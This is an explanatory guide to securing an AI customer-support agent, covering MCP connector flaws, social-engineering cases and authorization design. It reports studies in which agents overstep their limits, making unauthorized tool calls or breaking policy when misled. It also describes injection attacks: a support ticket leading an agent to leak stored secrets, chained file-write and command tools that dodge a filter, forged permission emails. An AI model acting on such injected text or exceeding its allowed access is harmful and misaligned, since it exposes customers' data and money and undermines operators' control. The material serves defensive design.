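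Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how long the flaw lasted. A researcher reported it on November 27, 2024, eight days after Anthropic released the server. A Datadog engineer found it independently and sent Anthropic a patch on April 1, 2025. Anthropic fixed the source code on May 29 and archived the project the same day, but the packages that people downloaded still contained the flaw. When Datadog published its findings in August, one of these packages was being downloaded 21,000 times a week. TrendAI found another still available on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, where it had been downloaded more than 100,000 times, and reported it to Docker on January 28, 2026. Docker confirmed the problem two days later and then removed the package.

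TrendAI simulated a support desk whose agent read tickets from a database and answered them. One ticket contained instructions written to look like an internal procedure. The agent carried them out in two database calls. The first read every row of a table that held login tokens and API keys. The second used `COMMIT;` to escape read-only mode and copied the secrets into a comment the customer could see.

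TrendAI argues that the flaw was unexploitable before AI agents, because no employee would accidentally type such a command into a read-only query tool. Park writes in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, "The bug didn't change. Its reachability did." That describes old staff tools well, but Anthropic wrote this connector for language models, so strangers' text could reach the flaw from the beginning. Datadog treats it as a classic SQL injection, a common defect that lets an attacker add commands to a database query.

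The agent didn't need a bug for its first call, because its login could already read the secrets. The bug only gave it a way to publish them. Most support agents can reply to customers, so an agent with the same access could reveal the secrets in a reply even after the company patched the connector.

Datadog's patch makes the database reject queries that contain more than one command and closes the connection after each call. Datadog also recommends a database login with restricted rights, but shows that this isn't enough by itself, because an attacker with very few rights could still escape the transaction and set a one-millisecond time limit on a shared connection, which would make other people's queries fail. AWS (2026), which had to fix a flaw in its own Postgres connector, still calls a dedicated login with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database then enforces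 the limit whatever command it receives.

Checking for known flaws has to include copied code. Trend Micro found a similar defect in Anthropic's reference server for SQLite, another database, after Anthropic had archived the server. Anthropic planned no patch, and other developers had already copied the code. A company using one of those copies might search for the copy's name and find no warning.

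### Harmless functions in sequence

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) describes an MCP server with two functions that each seem safe alone. `execute_command` runs commands but rejects any that contain forbidden words such as `rm`, which deletes files. `write_file` saves text to a file. An attacker can use `write_file` to save a script containing `rm`, then ask `execute_command` to run the script. `execute_command` accepts the request because the request itself contains no forbidden word. A programmer reading the code won't find a link between the two functions, because neither calls the other and the model creates the link when it chooses the order of the calls.

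In another case, the researchers used a server that controls a web browser. One function opened the attacker's website, another clicked its upload button, and a third uploaded a private file from the user's computer. The developer of a widely used server of this kind first told the researchers that the problem was outside the project's security scope, but about two weeks later changed how the server handled uploads.

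Zha and colleagues scanned 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 functions. Their software produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a sequence of functions. The 31% is a share of reports, not servers. A random sample of 100 servers gives a better idea of how many servers have such flaws. The scan had produced 20 reports of dangerous sequences in that sample, and the researchers reproduced 19 of them, on nine servers. When they ran only the last function in each of the 19 sequences, the harm didn't occur.

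Nine in 100 is probably an underestimate. With looser filters, the software found eight more real sequences in the same sample, along with many more false alarms. The researchers also looked only for sequences within a single server, but an agent may have access to several.

Zhao and colleagues looked for three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: bringing in text from outside, reading private information and sending information out. Of 1,360 servers, 370 (27.2%) had at least one of these abilities, but only two had all three. A security team that reviewed each server separately would therefore find a complete route for theft in almost none of them. But an agent connected to a web search, a file reader and an email program has all three abilities. The researchers tested ten such combinations and could steal data with nine. The sixth step of the inventory therefore has to cover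 every function the agent can reach, including those that belong to other tools.

### The shop's five functions

For the agent that the shop wants, an inventory of the support API could lead to these decisions:

| Function | Intended use | Widest possible use | Decision for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_customer` | An employee finds the record of the person on the phone | A stranger reads any customer's contact details, or copies all 500,000 records | Remove, because the web session already identifies the customer |
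| `list_orders` | An employee checks a caller's orders | A stranger reads anyone's purchase history | Narrow to the signed-in customer's orders, showing only what she needs to see |
| `change_email` | An employee updates the address of a caller they have identified | A stranger redirects another customer's notices and password resets | Remove |
| `issue_refund` | An employee repays a customer for a faulty order | A stranger sends any amount to any card | Narrow to the customer's own orders, the original card and a total of $100 per order |
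| `export_customers` | The marketing department gets a fresh customer list | A stranger downloads the whole list | Remove |

None of the five is fit to keep unchanged, even though none has a bug. Narrowing `issue_refund` means writing a new version without a card argument, so the model can't supply a card. The old version can stay for employees, who sometimes have good reason to refund a different card.

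To remove a function, the shop has to delete it from the list that the runtime sends to the model and give the agent a new login that can't call it. If the engineers make only the first change, `export_customers` is no longer on the list, but the agent's login still has permission to call it. A bug in the runtime, or a colleague who later adds a general-purpose function for sending requests to the API, could then make it available again.

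## Finding the checks that employees used to make

An inventory lists what a tool allows, but the employees who use it usually allow less. If Stack Overflow is right, much of a company's authorization consists of these extra limits, which are lost when an agent takes over. There is strong evidence that software often fails to enforce such limits, but much weaker evidence that employees enforce them well.

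Software may not enforce a check that employees are supposed to make, as SIM swaps at mobile phone carriers show. In a SIM swap, a carrier moves a customer's number to a new SIM card, the chip that connects a phone to the network. A thief who obtains a swap receives the victim's calls and login codes, so support staff are supposed to authenticate callers first. Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, had research assistants request swaps on 50 prepaid accounts at five US carriers in 2019. In nine calls, the representative completed the swap although the caller had never authenticated. The carriers' systems accepted these swaps, so enforcing the rule was left to the staff.

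### What designers could rely on

Support staff limit misuse in several ways. They may notice that a request is implausible, call the customer back or ask a colleague. They also work slowly, and their employer knows who they are and can dismiss them.

Employees' slowness was the safest of these checks to rely on. A caller can talk an employee into one bad change but not into thousands, so it was reasonable for the shop's `find_customer` to have no limit while only employees used it.

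The risk of losing their jobs discourages employees from abusing a tool for their own ends. Designers could reasonably count on this deterrent if the logs name the person who acted. At the shop, those would have to be the support screen's logs, not the API's. But the deterrent gives little protection against a caller who lies well, because an employee who believes the lie thinks she is doing her job.

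Callbacks and second opinions are dependable if the company requires them every time. If they are optional, employees use them only when a request already seems odd. Designers had the least reason to rely on employees noticing this, because a thief who fails with one employee can hang up and try another. If each employee independently refused nine fraudulent requests in ten, a thief who made ten calls would still have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

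### The Twitter breach of July 2020

Attackers took advantage of this at Twitter in 2020. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates several cryptocurrency companies whose accounts they hijacked, investigated the breach. ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack* quotes its finding that on July 14 callers told several employees they were from the IT help desk. They said they were responding to a problem with the VPN, in this case the connection that staff at home used to reach Twitter's network. Such problems were common after Twitter moved to remote work that March, so the story was plausible. The attack then went as follows:

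1. The callers sent employees to a copy of Twitter's VPN login page.
2. As an employee typed a password there, the attackers entered it on the real page. This sent the employee a second-factor request, which some employees approved.
3. The first employee they deceived had no access to the account management tools. The attackers used that login to read internal web pages and find out who did.
4. They called those employees and captured their logins in the same way.
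5. They used the support tools to take over accounts.

Four employees gave up their logins, according to Cooley (2020) in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial*. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) reports that the attackers targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45 and opened the private messages of 36. They used Barack Obama's and Elon Musk's accounts, among others, to advertise a scam that took more than $118,000 in bitcoin.

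TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* quotes the DFS finding that several employees reported the calls to Twitter's fraud monitoring team, while "at least one employee believed the Hackers' lies". DFS found no evidence that anyone at Twitter knowingly helped. The attackers could keep going after a refusal because they had so many other people to try. *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020) cites two former employees who said that over a thousand employees and contractors had been able to change users' account settings. Twitter declined to comment on the figure.

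The breach is weaker evidence of how well employees judge individual requests, because the attackers made the account changes themselves, using stolen logins. Like a carelessly connected agent, they had the staff's permissions without the staff's reasons for restraint, and the software behind the tools did not stop them.

The attackers did much worse where Twitter required a further step. They tried to download the archives of personal data that Twitter keeps for account owners. CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials* reports that they obtained seven, but 52 other requests failed because Twitter's policy was to verify them manually. DFS believed that requiring a second employee to verify high-level actions, or using hardware keys for logging in, could have prevented the hack. Twitter had already restricted access to national leaders' accounts after a rogue employee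 briefly deleted Donald Trump's. Menn and colleagues suggest that the restriction could explain why the attackers hijacked Joe Biden's account but not Trump's.

Attackers still use the same story. *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) describes callers who pose as IT support to steal logged-in sessions.

### How often staff let impostors through

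The SIM swap experiment measures employees' own decisions more directly. The callers pretended to know only the victim's name and phone number, and their only persuasion was a story about a faulty SIM card. They still succeeded in 39 of 50 calls. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon approved all 30 requests, while Tracfone approved six of ten and US Mobile three of ten.

At the three larger carriers, every caller eventually passed a check, but the checks were weak. Representatives accepted recently dialed numbers or details of the last payment as proof of identity. A thief can learn the first by tricking the victim into calling a particular number, and the second by buying a refill card and adding it to the victim's account. Callers could fail several questions and still get the swap by answering one correctly. One AT&T representative told the caller whether his guesses at a date were getting closer.

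Most of the 39 successes therefore came from employees following bad rules. Their judgment didn't make up for those rules, since none of the 30 representatives refused a caller who had already failed other questions. At Tracfone and US Mobile, the callers couldn't answer any of the questions and succeeded only when a representative skipped authentication.

These results are from 2019 and cover prepaid accounts, and T-Mobile later told the researchers that it had stopped using call logs to authenticate customers. But the fraud has continued. Cifas's *1,055% surge in unauthorised SIM swaps as mobile and telecoms sector hit* (2025) reports nearly 3,000 British cases in 2024, and Cavaglieri's *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud* cites Cifas's 2026 figures for a further 38% rise. These figures count reported cases, so they don't show how many attempts staff turned away.

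Failure rates are lower for some other tasks. European law lets people request the personal data that an organization holds about them. *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) cites a study in which 58 of 334 such requests (17%) produced data without any check on the sender. *GDPR* (2020) studied how websites handle these requests and found that 8.9% of the sites disclosed data regardless of who was really asking.

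A written rule doesn't guarantee the check either. Clorox is suing Cognizant, which ran its help desk, over a 2023 hack. Clorox says it had told Cognizant never to reset a login without verifying the person's identity, The Record reports. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that transcripts in the lawsuit allegedly show staff giving the hacker new passwords without asking any identifying questions. Cognizant says Clorox hired it for a narrow range of services, which it performed reasonably.

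Training does not reliably close the gap either. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an eight-month randomized trial with 19,500 health workers, in which two common kinds of training did little to reduce the risk from fraudulent emails. Explicit warnings had more effect in an experiment reported in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024), where 240 people played employees of an invented company and took a call from an AI impostor. Of those who received no warning, 77% gave away secrets, compared with 33% of those who received the strongest warning. The participants had no real job to lose, so actual employees might do better.

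### A fair baseline for an agent

An agent needs a lower error rate than the average support worker because it handles far more requests. If the shop's employees grant one in ten fraudulent requests and thieves manage 20 calls a week, the shop loses about two accounts a week. If thieves can send an agent 10,000 messages a week, the shop will lose 100 accounts a week even if the agent grants only one request in a hundred. It would still be unfair to expect the agent to catch every thief, since few companies have had an employee who did.

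It is better to compare the total harm under the old arrangement with the total harm with the agent over the same period, counting real customers turned away as harm. For *We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023), researchers opened accounts on 71 websites and then claimed to have lost their second login factor. They regained 37 accounts, four of them with no questions asked, and were locked out of 30, even though the accounts were theirs. Some websites argued that letting the researchers back in was harmless because the accounts were barely used, while others gave the same reason for locking them out.

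If software can make a check exactly, the agent should be compared with the software, regardless of how well employees made the check. A carrier's system could have blocked all nine unauthenticated SIM swaps by refusing to proceed until the representative had recorded a successful check.

### Recovering the checks

Stack Overflow advises asking what the person in the loop used to check. Employees are a good source, but they may leave out habits they no longer notice, or describe the official procedure instead of what they do. A company can combine several kinds of evidence:

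1. Read the runbooks (written instructions for handling each kind of request) and the training material, and note every condition, such as "only if" or "ask a supervisor".
2. Watch employees work and listen to calls. Whenever someone pauses or opens another screen before acting, ask what she is looking for.
3. Collect requests that employees refused or passed to a supervisor. These are in call notes and support tickets, because an employee who refuses never presses the button and the API has nothing to log.
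4. For each function in the inventory, compare the values and sequences that the API permits with those in a year of logs.
5. Ask employees to explain each difference.
6. Try to pass each check using only what a stranger could find out or arrange.

Documentation alone would miss a lot. Amft and colleagues compared websites' help pages with what happened when they tried to recover their accounts, and the two never matched perfectly. Internal runbooks may be more accurate than those customer-facing pages, but the Clorox case suggests that practice can differ from them too.

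If the API permits something that staff never do, a hidden check may be the reason. For example, the shop's `issue_refund` accepts any amount, but the logs might show no refund larger than the order total. Employees may have enforced that limit, or the support screen may have enforced it, in which case an agent that calls the API directly will bypass it. It's also possible that nobody ever asked for more. The logs aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the fifth step is necessary.

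The order of calls can also reveal a check. Suppose employees nearly always ran `list_orders` for a customer a minute or two before running `change_email`, although the runbook doesn't mention orders. The employees explain that they ask callers to name a recent purchase.

The last step keeps the company from turning a bad check into code. If the shop lets anyone place an order under a customer's email address, a thief can buy something cheap in her name, then call and pass the check by describing that order. He could do much the same with a refill card at a phone carrier.

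### Five checks behind `change_email`

For `change_email`, the shop might end up with this list:

| What an employee checks | What should replace the check |
|---|---|
| Does this person own the account? | Code: change only the account the customer is signed in to |
| Does the owner know about the request? | Code: send a confirmation link to the address on file |
| Has anything else just changed, such as the password? | Code: delay the change and warn the old address |
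| If the old mailbox is gone, what else proves ownership? | Human decision: an employee calls the number on file |
| Does the story make sense? | A reason to withhold the function from the agent |

For the ownership check, Stack Overflow proposes code that takes the requester's identity from the authenticated session, so nothing typed in the chat can alter it. This is stronger than asking about a purchase, but it fails if a thief is using the customer's session. For such cases, including a phone left unlocked, *The Security Implications of Data Subject Rights* (2019) recommends sending a confirmation link to the registered address. The link has to go to the old address, whereas in the Instagram breach it went to the new one.

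Adding a delay restores some of the time that employees used to take. Three of the websites in the study by Amft and colleagues waited three to 14 days before turning off a lost second factor, and meanwhile sent several warnings to the account's email address so that the real owner could object. Such warnings don't help customers who have lost access to their old mailbox, who most need support to change their email address. For them, an employee should call the phone number already on file, not one given in the request. Thieves can hijack phone numbers too, so the shop could require a second employee's approval if the number has changed recently.

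The last check is the hardest to replace. An employee may become suspicious because a caller hesitates over his own name or refers to the account as "hers", but the employee probably couldn't write a rule that covers the next odd call. The shop should not give the agent `change_email` until it knows what could make that judgment instead. The agent can send signed-in customers to the website's account page, where the code makes the first three checks, and pass everyone else to an employee.

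## Deciding whether the model can make those checks

The easiest way to replace an employee's checks is to add a paragraph to the agent's standing instructions. The shop could tell its agent to refund only the signed-in customer's orders, only to the original card and never more than $100, and trust the model to refuse everything else. This would take an afternoon and leave the support API unchanged.

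### The case for trusting the model

Some checks are hard to write as ordinary code. Code can't tell whether a customer's story makes sense, which was the last of the five checks behind `change_email`, but a model may notice when a story contradicts itself. A model can also handle requests nobody foresaw. If a customer wants half her refund now and the rest after a replacement lamp arrives, the shop's programmers probably haven't written a rule for that, but a model can work out what the existing rules imply.

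Models also follow explicit limits fairly well when nobody is attacking them. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave email assistants 100 threads in which a colleague asked for something the assistant's boss had authorized, such as creating a ticket, and something she hadn't, which meant writing to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the boss added that outside messages needed her approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped sending them, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%. Limits are therefore worth stating explicitly, even if something else also enforces them.

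Seeing a user's normal requests first also helps the model. In another of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated, and only 7.0% when the conversation already contained some legitimate requests. But a stranger who opens the shop's chat window usually starts a new conversation, so the agent would have no such history.

### How often models attempt unauthorized calls

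Models do much worse when someone is trying to mislead them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests in which an attacker controls something the model reads, such as an email or a product description. The attacker's text asks for a dangerous action, such as changing the account that receives a merchant's payouts. The naive version demands the action outright. The task-aligned version presents the same action as a step the model must take to finish the user's task.

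This change of wording can greatly increase how often a model attempts the unauthorized action. Mistral Large attempted it in 2.7% of naive trials and 45.9% of task-aligned ones. Gemma 3 12B went from zero to 57.1%, so a company that tested it only with naive attacks would have thought it safe. But task-aligned wording lowered the rate for Latam-GPT in Spanish from 24% to 4%.

A separate comparison of 27 models used task-aligned attacks throughout:

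| Group | Mean rate of unauthorized attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cost-optimized models | 60.3% | GPT-4o mini 100%, GLM-4.5-Air 100%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 98.0% |
| 15 flagship models | 18.9% | GLM-5.2 8.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0% |

The difference matters because a company whose agent answers thousands of chats a day has a reason to choose a cheap model. But both groups included models with high rates, so a high price doesn't guarantee a low rate.

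These are rates of attempts rather than breaches. Mellafe Zuvic ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment with imitation tools, planted strings in place of secrets, and destination addresses that lead nowhere. A trial counted as a successful attack if the model issued the unauthorized tool call or revealed the planted string. In a real system, the runtime or the API could still reject the call. If the shop's model tried to send a refund to a stranger's card, the narrowed `issue_refund` would prevent it because the function has no card argument. With the original function and the service account, the money would go out because nothing after the model would block the call.

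The zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is encouraging but doesn't show that the model is immune. Mellafe Zuvic leaves the trial counts for this comparison to a companion manuscript. With 50 trials, for instance, a true success rate of nearly 6% would still produce no successes one time in 20. The two group averages also have no confidence intervals. One author wrote all the attacks used in the paired tests, and each was limited to a single turn, so a persistent attacker would have more options.

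### Agents told to follow company policy

A customer can lie directly to an AI support agent instead of hiding instructions in a document. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) built an automated attacker called CRAFT to do this. It reads the company's policy, picks out the rules that block its request, and plans what to claim and what to leave unsaid. To cancel a ticket against the airline's policy, it might claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning the fare type.

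CRAFT succeeded in 70% of single attempts against an airline agent running on GPT-4o, and within four attempts in 85% of scenarios. A simulated customer who asked for the same forbidden things without a strategy succeeded 42.5% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates don't describe current agents, but the gap is a good reason not to judge an agent by how it handles ordinary customers.

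The researchers also gave retail agents a simple rule that they must authenticate the customer before any sensitive action. Within four attempts, CRAFT got GPT-4o to break this rule in 6.7% of scenarios and Qwen2.5 70B in 46.7%. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before each reply reduced violations in the airline tests, but CRAFT still succeeded within four attempts in more than 80% of cases, averaged over five models.

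CRAFT had the full policy, which a real attacker might not have. But the shop can't rely on keeping its rules secret, because attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal its instructions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise treating a prompt as configuration that outsiders may recover.

More recent agents still have trouble with dishonest customers. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) put agents in a mock bank with 17 tools and 698 internal documents, where a simulated caller tried 107 frauds. The best of four agents, running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, handled 64.5% safely, and the worst handled 49.5%. These agents received the relevant policy documents automatically. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them itself, its score fell to 51.0%.

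Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version made no unauthorized attempts in Mellafe Zuvic's comparison, scored 55.1% in the harder setting. These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. In *FraudBench*, an agent can fail without doing anything harmful, for example by refusing a request but giving the wrong reason when it passes the case to an employee. *FraudBench* also includes more varied frauds. Prompt injection was among the easier kinds, and the four agents stopped six to eight of nine attempts. They did worst with money mules, people who move stolen money through their own accounts, and stopped only one or two of nine. A money mule may be the verified owner of the account, so confirming her identity doesn't show whether the transfer is allowed.

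Pai and Xian call their results preliminary. They ran each fraud once and used a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, both to play the caller and to grade the conversation. They acknowledge that such a grader can pass a conversation in which the agent acted unsafely. They also didn't test any honest customers, so the scores don't show how often a cautious agent would turn them away.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) found that customer service agents running on openly available models mostly violated policy because they never checked it, rather than because they had concluded that an action was forbidden and took it anyway. This held even when a customer insisted after a refusal. Software can therefore help by showing the agent the relevant rule when it applies. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared two agent designs over 703 support conversations and found that explicitly modeling the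 policy's steps worked better than putting everything in a fixed prompt. With the steps modeled, GPT-4o-mini followed policy more closely than the larger GPT-4o did with the fixed prompt.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses software outside the model to enforce customer service rules. With Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this improved compliance without reducing task success in the conversations where the software blocked a call. Even these capable models therefore attempted calls that broke the rules.

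### Recent progress against prompt injection

Developers report prompt injection tests in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety testing, and the results have improved quickly. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against its successor, Opus 5. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 worked. That is strong evidence of progress, although a model that fails in 2.3% of such scenarios would still pass all 129 about one time in 20.

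OpenAI's models resist direct attacks, which the user types, better than indirect attacks, which arrive in other material. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October scores as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. An agent that reads support tickets is exposed to indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a public competition with 41 scenarios, in which attackers hid instructions in ordinary fields such as a customer's message or a product review.

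Results from one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the latter figure only to 57.1%.

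Older tests have also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored near the maximum on common robustness tests, so OpenAI trained a model to find attacks those tests miss. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but one working attack is enough to show that a model isn't immune.

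### Whether the weakness is structural

David C argues that better training will never guarantee protection against prompt injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which mark input as data so that the database never runs it as a command. A language model has no such mechanism, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can train it to prioritize trusted instructions, or mark outside text as data, but it may still follow instructions in that text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent failures, also calls the problem architectural and says a better system prompt won't remove it. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

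This argument explains why nobody can currently promise that a model will resist every injection. It doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed, and the results for Opus 5 suggest that the success rate can become very low in some settings.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise a different problem, which would remain even if a model could separate instructions from data perfectly. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The statement about approval is a claim rather than an instruction, and it may be true. If the agent ignores every such claim, it will refuse legitimate refunds, but believing them all would lead it to pay fraudulent ones.

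They tested this with an email assistant whose user had asked it only to read and summarize. An attacking model wrote emails designed to make the assistant send a reply, and revised them after each failure, for up to 15 rounds in each of three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply in 0.67% of cases when the emails were unrevised, and in 96.7% of 150 scenarios when the attacker could revise them. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user giving permission. The best of these emails also worked on other models without further changes, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

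Filters that look for injections did little better than guessing at separating emails with false claims of authority from otherwise identical ones. A Llama model trained to resist injections did worse than the original, sending unauthorized replies to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the original. Newer models may do better, but the jump from 0.67% to 96.7% shows that a good score against fixed attacks can be a poor predictor of results against an attacker who adapts.

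### When the model doesn't know who is asking

Even a perfectly obedient model can't apply a rule without the necessary facts. Suppose the shop's instructions say to refund only the signed-in customer's orders, and someone in the chat asks for a $30 refund on order 7730. If the runtime doesn't give the model the signed-in customer's identity, the model can't check whether the order belongs to that customer. Asking the person in the chat wouldn't help, because the model couldn't verify the answer.

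Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove the general point. Let *p* be the probability that an agent acts on a request, given everything it can see. If a genuine request and a fraudulent one look identical to the agent, *p* must be the same for both. The agent then completes a fraction *p* of the fraudulent requests and refuses a fraction 1 − *p* of the genuine ones. At *p* = 0.01, it stops 99% of thieves and 99% of owners. Training can change *p*, but the two error rates will always add to 1.

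Whether such identical cases exist depends on what the agent can verify, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. The proof doesn't show that they must exist, so the "may always" in the paper's title is a prediction. The shop can remove the ambiguity about order 7730 because the web session identifies the customer. The forged permissions in the email test worked because the assistant couldn't check what its user had written.

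The same question applies to the Instagram breach. If Meta's model didn't have access to the email address on file, instructing it to match addresses would not have helped. If it did have access, it might have compared the addresses, but a line of ordinary code could have done so too, and nobody could have persuaded the code to skip the check. Often, when a system can give the model the fact it needs for a check, code can make the check instead.

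### What a 1% failure rate means

A model that wrongly grants one fraudulent request in 100 would look reliable in a demonstration. If a thief can try 500 times and each attempt is independent, his chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

He could expect about five successes in 500 attempts, and would have a 50% chance of at least one by attempt 69. The model would have to fail no more than about once in 50,000 attempts to keep his chance of succeeding within 500 attempts to 1%. By the same calculation, Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts would rise to 49% within 500.

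Real attempts aren't independent, so the calculation can be too pessimistic. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface had carried the same 17.8% risk, attackers would almost certainly have succeeded within 200 attempts, but the actual success rate was 78.6%. Some scenarios evidently resist repeated attacks. However, a thief who fails with one request can switch to another, and he can learn from each refusal, as the attacking model did in the email test. The shop shouldn't assume that its 1% consists of requests nobody will find.

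A sensible rule is to let the model make a check only if the company could tolerate someone getting past it every time. For the shop's agent, code must check whose order it is, control which card receives the money and enforce the $100 limit. The model can judge whether a customer's description of a broken lamp deserves a refund, because a customer who lies gains at most $100 on her own order. It can also decide how to word a refusal and when to pass an odd conversation to an employee.

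Instructions are still useful on top of the checks that code enforces, because a model that refuses early can explain the policy to an honest customer, but they aren't a reason to loosen the code. If the rule bars the model from making a check and nobody can write that check as code, as with the judgment behind `change_email`, the decision should stay with an employee.

David C endorses a stricter version from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the stranger's rights, no matter what the email persuaded it to try.

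## Making each call carry the requester's own authority

Limiting an agent to the rights of the person it is serving directly remedies the confused deputy problem. If Hardy's compiler had opened the debugging file with the user's rights, the operating system would have refused to open the billing records, and nobody would have had to foresee the trick. An agent can work the same way if every tool call carries the requester's own authority to the API.

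Narrowing the agent's own login is not enough. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing list thread that Miller (2026) started, the computer scientist Alan Karp argues that least privilege, giving a program only the permissions it needs, solves other problems but not this one. The shop's agent serves 500,000 customers, so it needs access to all of their orders. Even the narrowest permanent login that lets it work also lets it show one customer another's purchases. Similarly, if Tymshare's compiler could have written only to `(SYSX)STAT`, a user could still have named that file and destroyed the statistics.

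### Where the customer's identity comes from

The shop's `list_orders` has to find out whose orders to return. There are four ways to tell it:

| Design | What the API receives | What a misled model can read |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | A login that is the same for everyone, and a name or order number | Any customer's orders |
| Service account, with a customer ID from the model | The same login, and a number the model wrote | Any customer's orders |
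| Service account, with a customer ID from the runtime | The same login, and a number from the web session | Only the signed-in customer's orders |
| Delegated token | A signed statement of who the customer is and which program is acting for her | Only the signed-in customer's orders |

When the model supplies a customer ID, the API returns only that customer's records, but the ID doesn't establish who is asking. The model may have copied the number from the chat, a comment on an order or a web page, and the API can't detect a substitution because another customer's ID is also valid. Quarkslab's medical assistant had this flaw, since its function accepted any patient number. Writing the correct ID into the model's instructions makes accidental errors rarer, but the model still has to copy it into each call, and injected text can lead it to write a different one.

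The runtime can instead ignore any ID the model writes and insert the one from the web session. For a small shop this is a reasonable first step, because nothing in the conversation can change the ID. But the API still accepts any ID from any program with the service account, so a bug in the runtime, or a second program that uses the same login, would expose every account again.

A delegated token removes that weakness because the API can verify the customer's identity for itself. The agent also never has to look up what each customer may do. Karp points out that giving a deputy this information can break company policy or even the law, and mentions HIPAA, the US health privacy act.

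### Exchanging one token for another

The customer's session is a login for the website, so the runtime has to trade evidence of it for something the support API accepts. The usual method is token exchange, part of OAuth, a family of standards for giving a program limited access on a user's behalf. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, published in January 2020 and also known as RFC 8693, defines the procedure. In the shop it could go like this:

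1. The customer signs in, and the shop's authorization server (the program that issues tokens) gives the runtime a token for her session.
2. Before a tool call, the runtime sends this token back with its own credentials and requests permission to read orders at the support API.
3. The authorization server checks both and signs a new token. The new token identifies customer 48213 as the person whose rights apply and the shop's agent as the program acting for her. It works only at the support API, only for reading orders and only for five minutes.
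4. The runtime attaches the new token to the tool call. The API checks the signature, the expiry time, the intended service and the permitted action, then takes the customer's number from the token.

The standard distinguishes delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity, from impersonation, in which the API can't tell the agent from the customer. The shop should choose delegation. Its logs will then show which calls the agent made, and the API can allow the agent to do less than the customer. For example, the API can reject a change of email address from the agent but accept one the customer makes on the website.

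Some of the rights in the token will let the agent do things for the customer that she can't do herself, such as call `issue_refund`. The shop therefore has to define a right such as "receive refunds on her own orders" and have the authorization server include it in the token. OAuth's usual permissions, called scopes, are often too coarse for this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of `files.read`, which doesn't specify a purpose, a set of documents or a number of uses. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry such details for a single transaction.

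Step 3 limits the token to one service so that a service that receives it can't use it elsewhere. If the shop's parcel carrier received a token that also worked at the support API, a dishonest employee of the carrier could use it to read the customer's orders. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires the agent's side to state which server a token is for, and each server to check that the token is meant for it. According to the specification, this works only if the authorization server supports the feature.

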